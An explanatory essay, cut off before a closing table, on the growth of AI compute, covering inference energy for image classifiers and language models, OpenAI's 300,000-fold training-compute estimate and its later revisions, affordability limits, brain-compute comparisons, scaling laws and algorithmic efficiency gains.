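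If EfficientNet-B1 ran at the same operations per second as EfficientNet-B0, it would use about 0.09 joules per picture, almost the same as the estimate for AlexNet in 2012. AlexNet would also have run below the K20X's peak, so its true energy use was higher than that estimate. Energy per picture at a fixed operation count therefore probably fell, but by much less than the sevenfold drop given by simple division. This still fits the conclusion that general-use networks improved at roughly constant energy.

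Hardware therefore fell far behind the models for users who needed the highest accuracy. A phone maker could avoid the problem by choosing a smaller network, one of the remedies the Notre Dame group had proposed.

### Google's production models

Networks that a company runs for its customers are a better test than contest entries, because somebody pays for every inference. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that such networks grew by about 50% a year. For ImageNet networks, Jouppi gives a faster rate of 78% a year, or tenfold in four years. The table compares these rates with the chips' efficiency gains.

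| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over about six years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per image, most accurate ImageNet networks | 2.5× | 215× |
| Size of ImageNet networks, Jouppi's estimate | 1.8× | 32× |
| Google's production networks | 1.5× | 11× |
| Peak operations per joule, leading chips | 1.4× | 7.5× |
| Peak operations per joule, 32-bit K20X to 8-bit T4 | 2.2× | 110× |

Google's networks grew only slightly faster than the long-run efficiency of leading chips. For operators that could also switch from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers, peak efficiency grew much faster than the networks. Only the record-setting ImageNet networks grew faster than the combined gains from better chips and lower precision.

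Production networks probably grew more slowly because they have to meet limits on cost and response time. An application that must answer within 7 milliseconds can't use a network with 200 times the operations, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Even 1.5-fold annual growth is a problem for chip designers, who have to plan up to eight years ahead. Over eight years it amounts to a factor of 26. Jouppi therefore recommends giving a chip more memory than current networks need. This raises the initial cost, but the chip stays useful for longer.

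### From one pass to thousands

Language models ended this near-balance. A standard language model performs about two operations per weight for every token it processes, so

operations per answer ≈ 2 × weights used per token × number of tokens

Both the number of weights and the number of tokens have grown. Desislavov and colleagues list GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, at 30 billion operations for 128 tokens, and GPT-3, from May 2020, at 740 trillion for 2,048 tokens. Operations per token rose about 1,500-fold in two years, from 0.23 billion to 361 billion. They estimate that Nvidia's A100 of 2020 delivered 183 billion operations per joule on language networks. At that rate, one GPT-3 token would take about 2 joules, more than 20 times the energy used to process a whole picture with AlexNet.

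An image classifier needs one pass per image, while a chatbot needs one for every token it generates. At two operations per weight, a 500-token answer from a model that uses 200 billion weights per token would take 200 trillion operations, or 140,000 times as many as AlexNet needs for one image. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need proportionally fewer operations.

In the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy of a typical query to a model with more than 200 billion weights, using the number of tokens a server produces per second, the server's power and the data centre's overheads. For Nvidia's H100, their median is 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules), and the middle half of their estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60. They consider widely quoted estimates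 4 to 20 times too high, because those assume less efficient operation than large providers achieve.

Reasoning models get better results on hard problems by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer, which multiplies the number of tokens. For queries 15 times as long as typical ones, Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.91 watt-hours (about 14,000 joules), 13 times the energy of a typical query. They attribute the increase both to the extra tokens and to servers handling fewer users at once. Longer answers need larger KV caches, which leave room for fewer users in a batch. By the same estimates, better models, software and chips could together reduce energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, which would roughly offset the extra energy used by long reasoning.

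The cost of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, as it did for image classifiers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but the cost fell only threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, since they also depend on competition and profit margins.

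Users therefore face much the same choice as the phone makers of 2018. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) contrasts two possible futures for the industry, one in which everybody runs the largest models on the best hardware and another in which users prefer much smaller models that perform almost as well.

Hardware and software have also continued to improve on current workloads. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Demand for tokens may nevertheless be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it is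 more than tripling.

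## The growth of training compute: the 300,000-fold estimate

Training compute grew much faster than compute per inference. OpenAI estimated that the number of operations in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Most of the increase came from running more chips for longer. Later work confirms the fast growth over those five years, but a few unusually large projects at the end strongly affected the estimate. Growth has since been slower.

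### What OpenAI counted

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the estimate in May 2018 in an OpenAI blog post, *AI and compute*. They measured the compute used to train a single model, because they thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The capacity of the largest data centre would have been a poorer guide, since one training run could use only a limited number of chips at once.

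The 300,000-fold estimate is based on 15 systems, chosen because they were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. They include the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, Google's translation system and several game-playing programs.

Their unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. They tried to count the operations the chips actually performed, and counted a multiply-accumulate as two. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, although it takes far less energy.

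The first version of the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, including a chart caption that gives the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months. The change to 3.4 therefore seems to be due to rounding. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, from 12-fold growth with a doubling time of 18 months to 7-fold growth with a doubling time of two years.

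### Two estimates for AlexNet

OpenAI's preferred method was to count operations:

operations = multiply-accumulates per image × 2 × 3 × images × passes through the data

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, because it computes derivatives for both the weights and the activations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

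724 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

When a paper gave too little detail for this, OpenAI worked from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. From its own experience, OpenAI assumed that GPUs run at 33% of their peak:

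2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounds this to 0.0058. The two methods agree because the cards must have run at about 31% of their peak. OpenAI published results from both methods for four other systems.

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
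| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The two estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.4. For Deep Speech 2, however, OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50%. At the usual 33%, the second estimate would have been 0.16, about half the first. OpenAI's stated aim of being correct within a factor of two to three therefore seems realistic.

The figure for Google's translation system, 79 petaflop/s-days, is the least certain of those with a published calculation. OpenAI started from a training run of about 2.5 petaflop/s-days and scaled it up to the production model, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. The right multiplier could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 100, and OpenAI used 32.

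### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The growth factor and the doubling time are consistent with each other:

log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18.2 doublings

18.2 doublings × 3.4 months ≈ 62 months

AlexNet dates from September 2012, and the AlphaGo Zero paper came out 61 months later, in October 2017.

A 300,000-fold increase implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,600 petaflop/s-days of training compute. OpenAI published calculations for 11 of the 15 systems in its analysis, but not for AlphaGo Zero, on which the headline figure depends. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives enough detail for a rough count. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, and in most of them its network evaluated a new position.

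Suppose that a game lasts 211 moves, as *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes. The network has 40 blocks. If each contains two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and 256 channels, the width of the networks in the earlier AlphaGo Lee, then on a board of 361 points

80 layers × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 × 2 ≈ 34 billion operations per evaluation

29 million × 211 × 1,600 × 34 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ operations ≈ 3,900 petaflop/s-days

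This estimate is 2.4 times the figure that OpenAI's growth factor implies, but within OpenAI's stated margin of error. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because simulations that reach the end of a game need no evaluation.

Only 0.2% of this compute went into adjusting weights. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. If training on a position takes three times the operations of a forward pass, that comes to 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The rest was inference, since playing a game only requires running the network. Almost all of the largest training run of the period was therefore well suited to Google's first TPU, a chip that can only do inference.

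### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Silver and colleagues don't state how many machines played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* works it out for an earlier, three-day run from the thinking time of 0.4 seconds per move:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 3 days ≈ 1,595 machines

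At four TPUs per machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs. The same method gives 708 machines, or about 2,800 TPUs, for the 40-day run. These TPUs would have needed 16% utilisation to match OpenAI's total.

| Quantity | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | Increase | Doublings (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 GTX 580s | about 2,800 TPUs | 1,400× | 10 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations/s) | 1.58 | 92 | 58× | 6 |
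| Length of run | 5.5 days | 40 days | 7.3× | 3 |
| Utilisation | 31% | 16% | 0.5× | −1 |
| Training compute | | | 300,000× | 18 |

The number of chips is uncertain. The network in the 40-day run had twice as many blocks as the one in the three-day run, so each move may have taken twice as long, which would mean about 5,700 TPUs at 8% utilisation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play its games, so either number is plausible. A higher chip count goes with a lower utilisation, so the product of the two stays the same.

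OpenAI wrote that custom hardware had contributed to the trend, but that the main cause was researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The breakdown supports this, with more chips and longer runs accounting for 13 of the 18 doublings and faster chips for six. Only about half of those six came from specialisation. Nvidia's P100, a 2016 GPU, was already 6.7 times as fast as a GTX 580 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the TPU's specialised design and 8-bit numbers added a further factor of nine.

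OpenAI's remark was about operations per second at a given price, so comparing dollars is a fairer test. Two GTX 580s cost about $1,000 when new. OpenAI believed the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 had cost single-digit millions of dollars. Spending on hardware therefore rose between 1,000- and 9,000-fold, which is 10 to 13 doublings. Longer runs account for another three, which leaves two to five for hardware that did more operations per dollar, so spending mattered more on this measure too.

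*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This cost covers energy and the share of the hardware's price that a training run uses up.

### How one run came to use thousands of chips

A training run can use more chips only if its work can be divided among them. The usual method in the early years was data parallelism, in which each chip processes part of a batch and the chips then combine their corrections to the weights. More chips mean larger batches, and beyond a certain size a larger batch improves each correction very little.

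OpenAI divides the growth into four periods. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on its chart used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, and bigger runs were less worthwhile because data parallelism gave diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found training methods that were easier to run in parallel.

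Neural Architecture Search, for example, looks for a good network design by training 12,800 candidate networks and comparing them. The candidates are largely independent, so 800 GPUs could share the work for 28 days. Games of self-play are also independent of each other, so AlphaGo Zero could spread them over hundreds of machines, while only 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers adjusted the weights.

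Such runs were also easier for companies that already owned many chips. OpenAI believed that inference took most of the compute for neural networks, and pointed out that a company could reuse chips it had bought for inference to train models.

### How much depends on the last few systems

OpenAI's figures show how uneven the growth was. The table gives the doubling time from AlexNet to each of five later systems. Each doubling time uses only two data points, whereas OpenAI fitted a line through its data.

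| Last system in the comparison | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 56× | 6.7 months |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 | 15,000× | 3.5 months |
| Xception (image classifier) | October 2016 | 5.0 | 930× | 5.0 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | 4,100× | 4.2 months |
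| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | about 1,600 | 300,000× | 3.4 months |

Data available at the end of 2015 gave a doubling time of almost seven months for training compute. Compute then rose 5,400-fold in the 22 months from Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 1.8 months.

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, "single-handedly warp the trend". Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. AlphaZero, which followed two months after AlphaGo Zero, took much less compute to train. In Go, it needed eight hours for the first 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At that rate, the whole run took about 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, or about a sixteenth of the TPU time estimated above for AlphaGo Zero.

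Errors in individual estimates matter less than the choice of systems. If AlphaGo Zero's true figure were three times higher or lower, the doubling time from AlexNet would be 3.1 or 3.7 months, because a threefold error adds or removes only 1.6 doublings out of 18.

The selection of projects is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that the data describe only the research projects with the most resources. They are relevant if progress depends on what the best-funded team can do, but much less relevant if it depends on the computing power that talented researchers typically have. OpenAI also didn't apply its criteria very strictly. The chart includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games with 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, or 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. Such a low value early in the series makes a fitted line steeper.

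### Influential results that used little compute

OpenAI listed several important results that used modest amounts of compute and left them out of its trend.

| Result | Date | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | less than 0.00045 |
| Variational autoencoders, a method of generating data | December 2013 | less than 0.0000055 |
| Generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete to produce realistic images | June 2014 | less than 0.006 |
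| Attention for translation | September 2014 | 0.018 |
| Adam, a method of adjusting weights | December 2014 | less than 0.0007 |
| The transformer | June 2017 | 0.089 |

The transformer's training run used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet's and about 1/18,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero's. The doubling time from AlexNet to the transformer would be 14 months. Yet the transformer probably had more influence on later AI than anything on OpenAI's chart from the same year, since it underlies today's language models. Researchers can show that a new method works in a small experiment, and the large training runs come later.

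Counting operations also leaves out improvements in how well networks use them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it required about 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold increase by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to estimate that effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold.

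The efficiency gain depends on details of the experiment. It would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also consider it unclear how far the result applies beyond image classification.

### Before 2012

OpenAI later added older systems, beginning with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Up to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that rate, the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years. OpenAI suggests that researchers before 2012 had less compute and were less willing to spend money on larger experiments. Booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the data, although the older estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten.

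Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a similar break in a much larger set of 123 systems. In their data, compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. They prefer to date the start of the faster period to 2010 rather than 2012, because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs before AlexNet and speech recognition specialists were turning to deep networks. Choosing one date over the other hardly changes the growth rates.

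### The re-estimate of 2022

For 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% range of 4.9 to 6.7. This is about fourfold growth a year, compared with more than elevenfold for a doubling time of 3.4 months. Forecasts such as Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) had relied on the faster rate.

The two analyses nevertheless give similar results for the years they both cover. For the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, Sevilla and colleagues use 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and find a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2, so the larger sample changes the estimate little. They attribute the overall gap to the additional years and to their separation of very large projects from the rest, either of which, they say, would explain it alone.

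A system counted as "large-scale" if it used far more compute than others of its time. The table shows the doubling times in months.

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (from September 2015) | 8.7 |

Sevilla and colleagues think a few companies began spending far more than anyone else in late 2015, creating a second trend well above the first. Ordinary systems continued to grow at their old pace, while growth among the largest slowed. OpenAI had mixed the two groups, so the jump from one to the other looked like faster growth. Sevilla and colleagues prefer this explanation to the simpler one that the first row allows, in which a single trend slowed after 2017.

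Events after 2017 fit this interpretation. Sevilla and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Their rough cost figures also fall, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero to $4.6 million for GPT-3.

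In their results, compute doubles more slowly over the whole period (every 5.7 months) than in either part (every 3.7 and 4.5 months). This is possible because the line for the second part starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the line for the first part ends. The huge projects of 2016 and 2017 raise the end of the first line, while most systems in the following years used much less compute.

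The division into two groups is partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that gave the same result, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Their estimate for large systems up to 2017 depends on only seven cases. They count only each system's final training run, because papers often don't report earlier trial runs.

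### Growth since 2018

Epoch AI also found a slowdown in its 2024 analysis, which covered models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release and excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. After about 2018, training compute for these models grew 4.2-fold a year. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, whereas runs of more than about 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

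Epoch AI has separately analysed where the growth since 2018 came from. The table compares its breakdown with the AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero estimates above, converted to yearly rates.

| Quantity | AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, per year | Since 2018, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4.2× | 1.7× |
| Speed per chip | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Length of run | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Utilisation | 0.9× | 1.1× |
| Training compute | 12× | 4.2× |

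The number of chips is still the largest contributor to growth in compute, although its growth has slowed the most. Longer training runs now account for about a third, but Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic. It estimated that runs for the largest language models would reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

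Training compute was still growing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending still accounts for most of the growth.

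## Forecasts of capability drawn from the compute trend

People soon cited OpenAI's 2018 estimate in forecasts of what AI would be able to do. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, might be near. Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They were right that compute would grow much more slowly than tenfold a year, but most of them did not expect AI to become as capable as it did, by a wide margin.

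The optimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing about tenfold a year.
2. More training compute produces more capable systems.
3. AI will therefore become much more capable within a few years.

### Why OpenAI thought growth could continue

Start-ups were designing AI chips in 2018, and some promised large gains in operations per watt within a year or two. OpenAI also expected researchers to combine different ways of using many chips at once, such as testing many network designs while splitting the training of each among many machines. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so training runs on equipment worth a few million dollars were far from an absolute limit.

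OpenAI conceded that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. It claimed only that nobody could be confident the trend would stop soon. Brockman went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected five more years of such growth from proven hardware alone.

### Carey's calculation of the limits

In July 2018 Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute. Carey started from $10 million, a rough estimate of the cost of AlphaGo Zero's computing, including trial runs. On OpenAI's trend, the compute used in the largest experiment grew tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of an operation fell more slowly, taking 4 years to fall tenfold at the average rate over a quarter of a century and 12 years at the recent rate. Carey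 concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years.

Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so Carey took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. Carey set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which is about the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak.

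years to the limit = log₁₀(limit ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise in cost

companies: 3.3 × (1.13 to 1.39) ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

US government: 4.3 × (1.13 to 1.39) ≈ 4.9 to 6.0 years

To find how fast costs rise, Carey mistakenly subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error moves every limit three to six months earlier.

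If new hardware made computing another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, or about ten years in all. After that, the economy would have to grow tenfold a year to sustain it. Carey called these figures upper bounds, since the trend could end earlier if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped.

### Comparing training runs with brains

Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it ended. Suppose an AI had a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar data, and enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years. It should then be able to learn what an 18-year-old has learned. The median estimate for simulating a brain was 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1,000 petaflop/s:

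1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 ≈ 7 million petaflop/s-days

| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, lowest estimate | 200 |
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 7 million |
| 18 years of a brain, highest estimate | 70 trillion |
| 300 years of a brain, median estimate | about 100 million |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10³¹ |

The 300-year figure allows for AI learning more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour per game.

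AlphaGo Zero's training had already used more compute than the lowest 18-year estimate. If the trend continued until companies ran out of money, training compute would pass the median too. Simulating evolution would remain out of reach for decades. Carey thought AGI would take less compute than simulating evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm, but he did not know whether it would take more or less than the 300-year figure.

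### Lohn and Musser on costs, chips and traffic jams

Three and a half years later, *AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the affordability calculation with newer prices. It put the price of a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on rented TPU v3 chips running at peak speed. At constant prices, a single training run on OpenAI's trend line would soon cost as much as some of the largest projects in history.

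| The run costs as much as | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy's annual output | – | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would hardly change these dates. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the run would cost as much as US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. When costs double every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in the price moves a date by only 11 months.

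Lohn and Musser thought the supply of chips might run out even sooner. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips each year, a figure they considered too high. At that rate, a training run that followed the trend would need all the world's data-centre AI chips for three years by the end of 2025.

Some experts also doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already had, because the chips had to exchange results constantly and the delays grew with the number of chips. One copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021 with 530 billion weights, filled 280 GPUs.

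Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already broken. They thought compute would probably keep growing, but more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications. They advised governments to invest in skilled researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing.

### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, questioned the link between compute and capability in a post for AI Impacts in late 2018. He argued that researchers already knew what AI systems could do when OpenAI published its figures. The figures showed that these results had taken much more compute than people had thought, so each unit of compute must have achieved less than they had thought. Faster growth in compute would also reach its financial limits sooner. If compute was the main driver of progress,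 progress should soon slow down, leaving AI less impressive at that point than people had hoped.

Garfinkel noted that observers of other fields usually see rising inputs as a bad sign. For example, drug companies' research spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed roughly constant, and people in the industry treat this as bad news.

The argument allows an exception if independent evidence showed how much compute human-level AI needs, and that having this amount would be nearly sufficient to build it. Faster growth in compute would then bring the date of human-level AI forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make every step of that case convincing.

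*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, put the disagreement into a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute is higher than people thought, either capability is higher too or the algorithms are worse. Garfinkel's argument assumes that people had judged capability correctly, so the algorithms must be worse. The reply accepted that lowering the estimate of the algorithms was the natural default, but disputed that human-level AI must therefore be further away, because compute was approaching the level of a brain. It used a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations per second, because an AI needs to match only the brain's useful computation, not its chemistry. That reduces the 18-year milestone, the computation a brain performs in 18 years, to about 66,000 petaflop/s-days. The reply forecast a project of that size within five years, even if growth slowed.

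One commenter pointed out that many researchers base their forecasts on the results they see, not on comparisons with the brain. Those who extrapolated recent results without knowing how fast compute was growing should expect human-level AI later than they had forecast. Whether OpenAI's data are good or bad news therefore depends on the kind of forecast being corrected.

### Scaling laws

Both sides lacked measurements of how much extra compute improves a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) supplied some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as model size, training data and compute increase, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth and width mattered little within a wide range.

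A textbook-style treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes such a scaling law as a power law with a floor. In symbols:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

In the formula L = L∞ + aC^(−α), L is the loss, C is the compute, L∞ is the lowest loss the model can approach, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. For language models, α is often small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the loss above L∞, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. The 300,000-fold increase in compute that OpenAI reported would remove 47%.

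These numbers support Garfinkel's view that each unit of compute yields little, and less as the total grows. But scaling laws made the returns predictable, so a company could estimate the result of a large run before paying for it. A small change in loss also does not necessarily mean a small change in what a model can do. According to Lohn and Musser, GPT-3 learned to write passable computer code and simple music, although its developers had not explicitly aimed for either. The scaling laws hold only over the ranges researchers have tested, and they do not give the loss at which a particular ability appears.

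### Getting more from each operation

Researchers can measure the "algorithms" term in the equation by holding performance fixed and counting the operations needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

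They made rougher comparisons for other tasks.

| Task | Systems compared | Reduction in training compute | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, at ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet and EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years |
| Translation | Seq2Seq and the transformer | 61× | 3 years |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5× | 2 months |

The gains in Go and Dota 2 came from single teams improving their own systems over short periods, so they may not continue at that pace. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains for images to several general techniques, including shortcut connections between layers and a method of keeping activations within a steady range. The measurement is sensitive to details such as how quickly the training program reduced its step size, and changing this often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

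They still think the method understates progress, because it measures progress only from the point when a system first reaches a given performance. Simply enlarging DQN, the Atari-playing program, until it matched AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more, and the method doesn't count the compute saved by the invention that made AlphaGo practical.

Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold by 2018, which means that the progress of those years took an even larger increase in inputs than OpenAI had reported. Efficiency gains therefore don't by themselves answer Garfinkel's argument, but they matter for the future because they can continue after spending stops growing.

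### How fast are algorithms improving now?

Estimates of efficiency gains in training language models vary. A widely cited Epoch AI analysis found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 post and now runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes both Epoch AI's estimate and Amodei's. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with the size of the training run. If that advantage were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, and nobody had improved the transformer in between, Epoch AI's method would still report a tenfold gain from algorithms, although all of it came from larger runs. Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's figure counts some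 improvements twice. For example, if engineers write new software to keep a larger cluster of chips busy, the benefit already appears as extra compute.

By Byrnes's estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten. Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models and describes the post as quickly written. It includes a check against a real example, though. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by early 2026, a 600-fold drop. A plausible breakdown is

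6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used records from a public contest in which programmers train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the data and the model's size held constant, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises that factor to about 2.2. Some tricks from the contest probably don't work on larger models, but the contest also can't show gains that appear only at large scale.

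If much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on larger training runs, a slowdown in compute would slow that progress too, so the two factors in the equation are not independent.

### Extrapolation and actual training runs

Growth in training compute fell behind OpenAI's trend almost immediately. The table projects that trend from AlphaGo Zero's roughly 1,600 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, assuming a tenfold increase each year. GPT-3's figure comes from Lohn and Musser. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to exceed 10²⁶. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, is an Epoch AI estimate published by Our World in Data in December 2026.

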